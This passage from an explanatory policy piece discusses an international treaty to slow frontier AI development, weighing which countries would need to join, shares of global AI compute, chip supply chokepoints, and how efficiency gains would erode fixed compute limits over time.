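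Under the treaty, two governments would supervise the world's AI chips and decide what research to forbid. Scher and colleagues concede that this creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the present race creates more. This is plausible if the winner of a race would gain overwhelming power, but less so if several countries would reach superintelligence at about the same time. Countries without frontier companies might also resent the arrangement since, as Sinha notes, every measure to slow China would also slow India. Countries in India's position would probably want a vote on the council or a share of the permitted computing power before they agreed to inspections.

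### How many countries would have to take part

How many countries must take part depends on how long the slowdown should last and how much training it should allow. Scher and Thiergart think the United States could control frontier AI alone, at least in the short term, if export controls and strong security preserved its lead. The United States could also impose Amodei's waiting period alone, since a US law would cover every company that has produced a frontier model since 2023. But Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a few long waits could use up the lead.

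Adding China would bring in the strongest follower and raise the share of AI compute under the agreement to about 82%, by Epoch AI's estimates. The remaining 18% would still be about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, enough to train many models on the scale of GPT-4. American companies own many of these chips, so the US government could control some of their use, but it would have less power over a foreign government that had bought its own chips.

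To control the supply of new chips, the agreement would need the help of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Together with the United States and China, these governments could keep most new advanced chips from a country that refused to join. They could not inspect chips already in other countries, so those with large data centres, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, would also have to admit inspectors.

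A limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites would require almost every country to cooperate, because universities and small companies in most of them could afford that many. A higher limit would involve fewer governments but become outdated sooner. If 10,000 H100s can reach a certain capability in a month today, and the compute required keeps halving every eight months, then two years from now 1,250 could reach it in a month, and four years from now about 160 could. An agreement that a few governments could enforce in 2026 might therefore need dozens of governments to enforce it by 2030.
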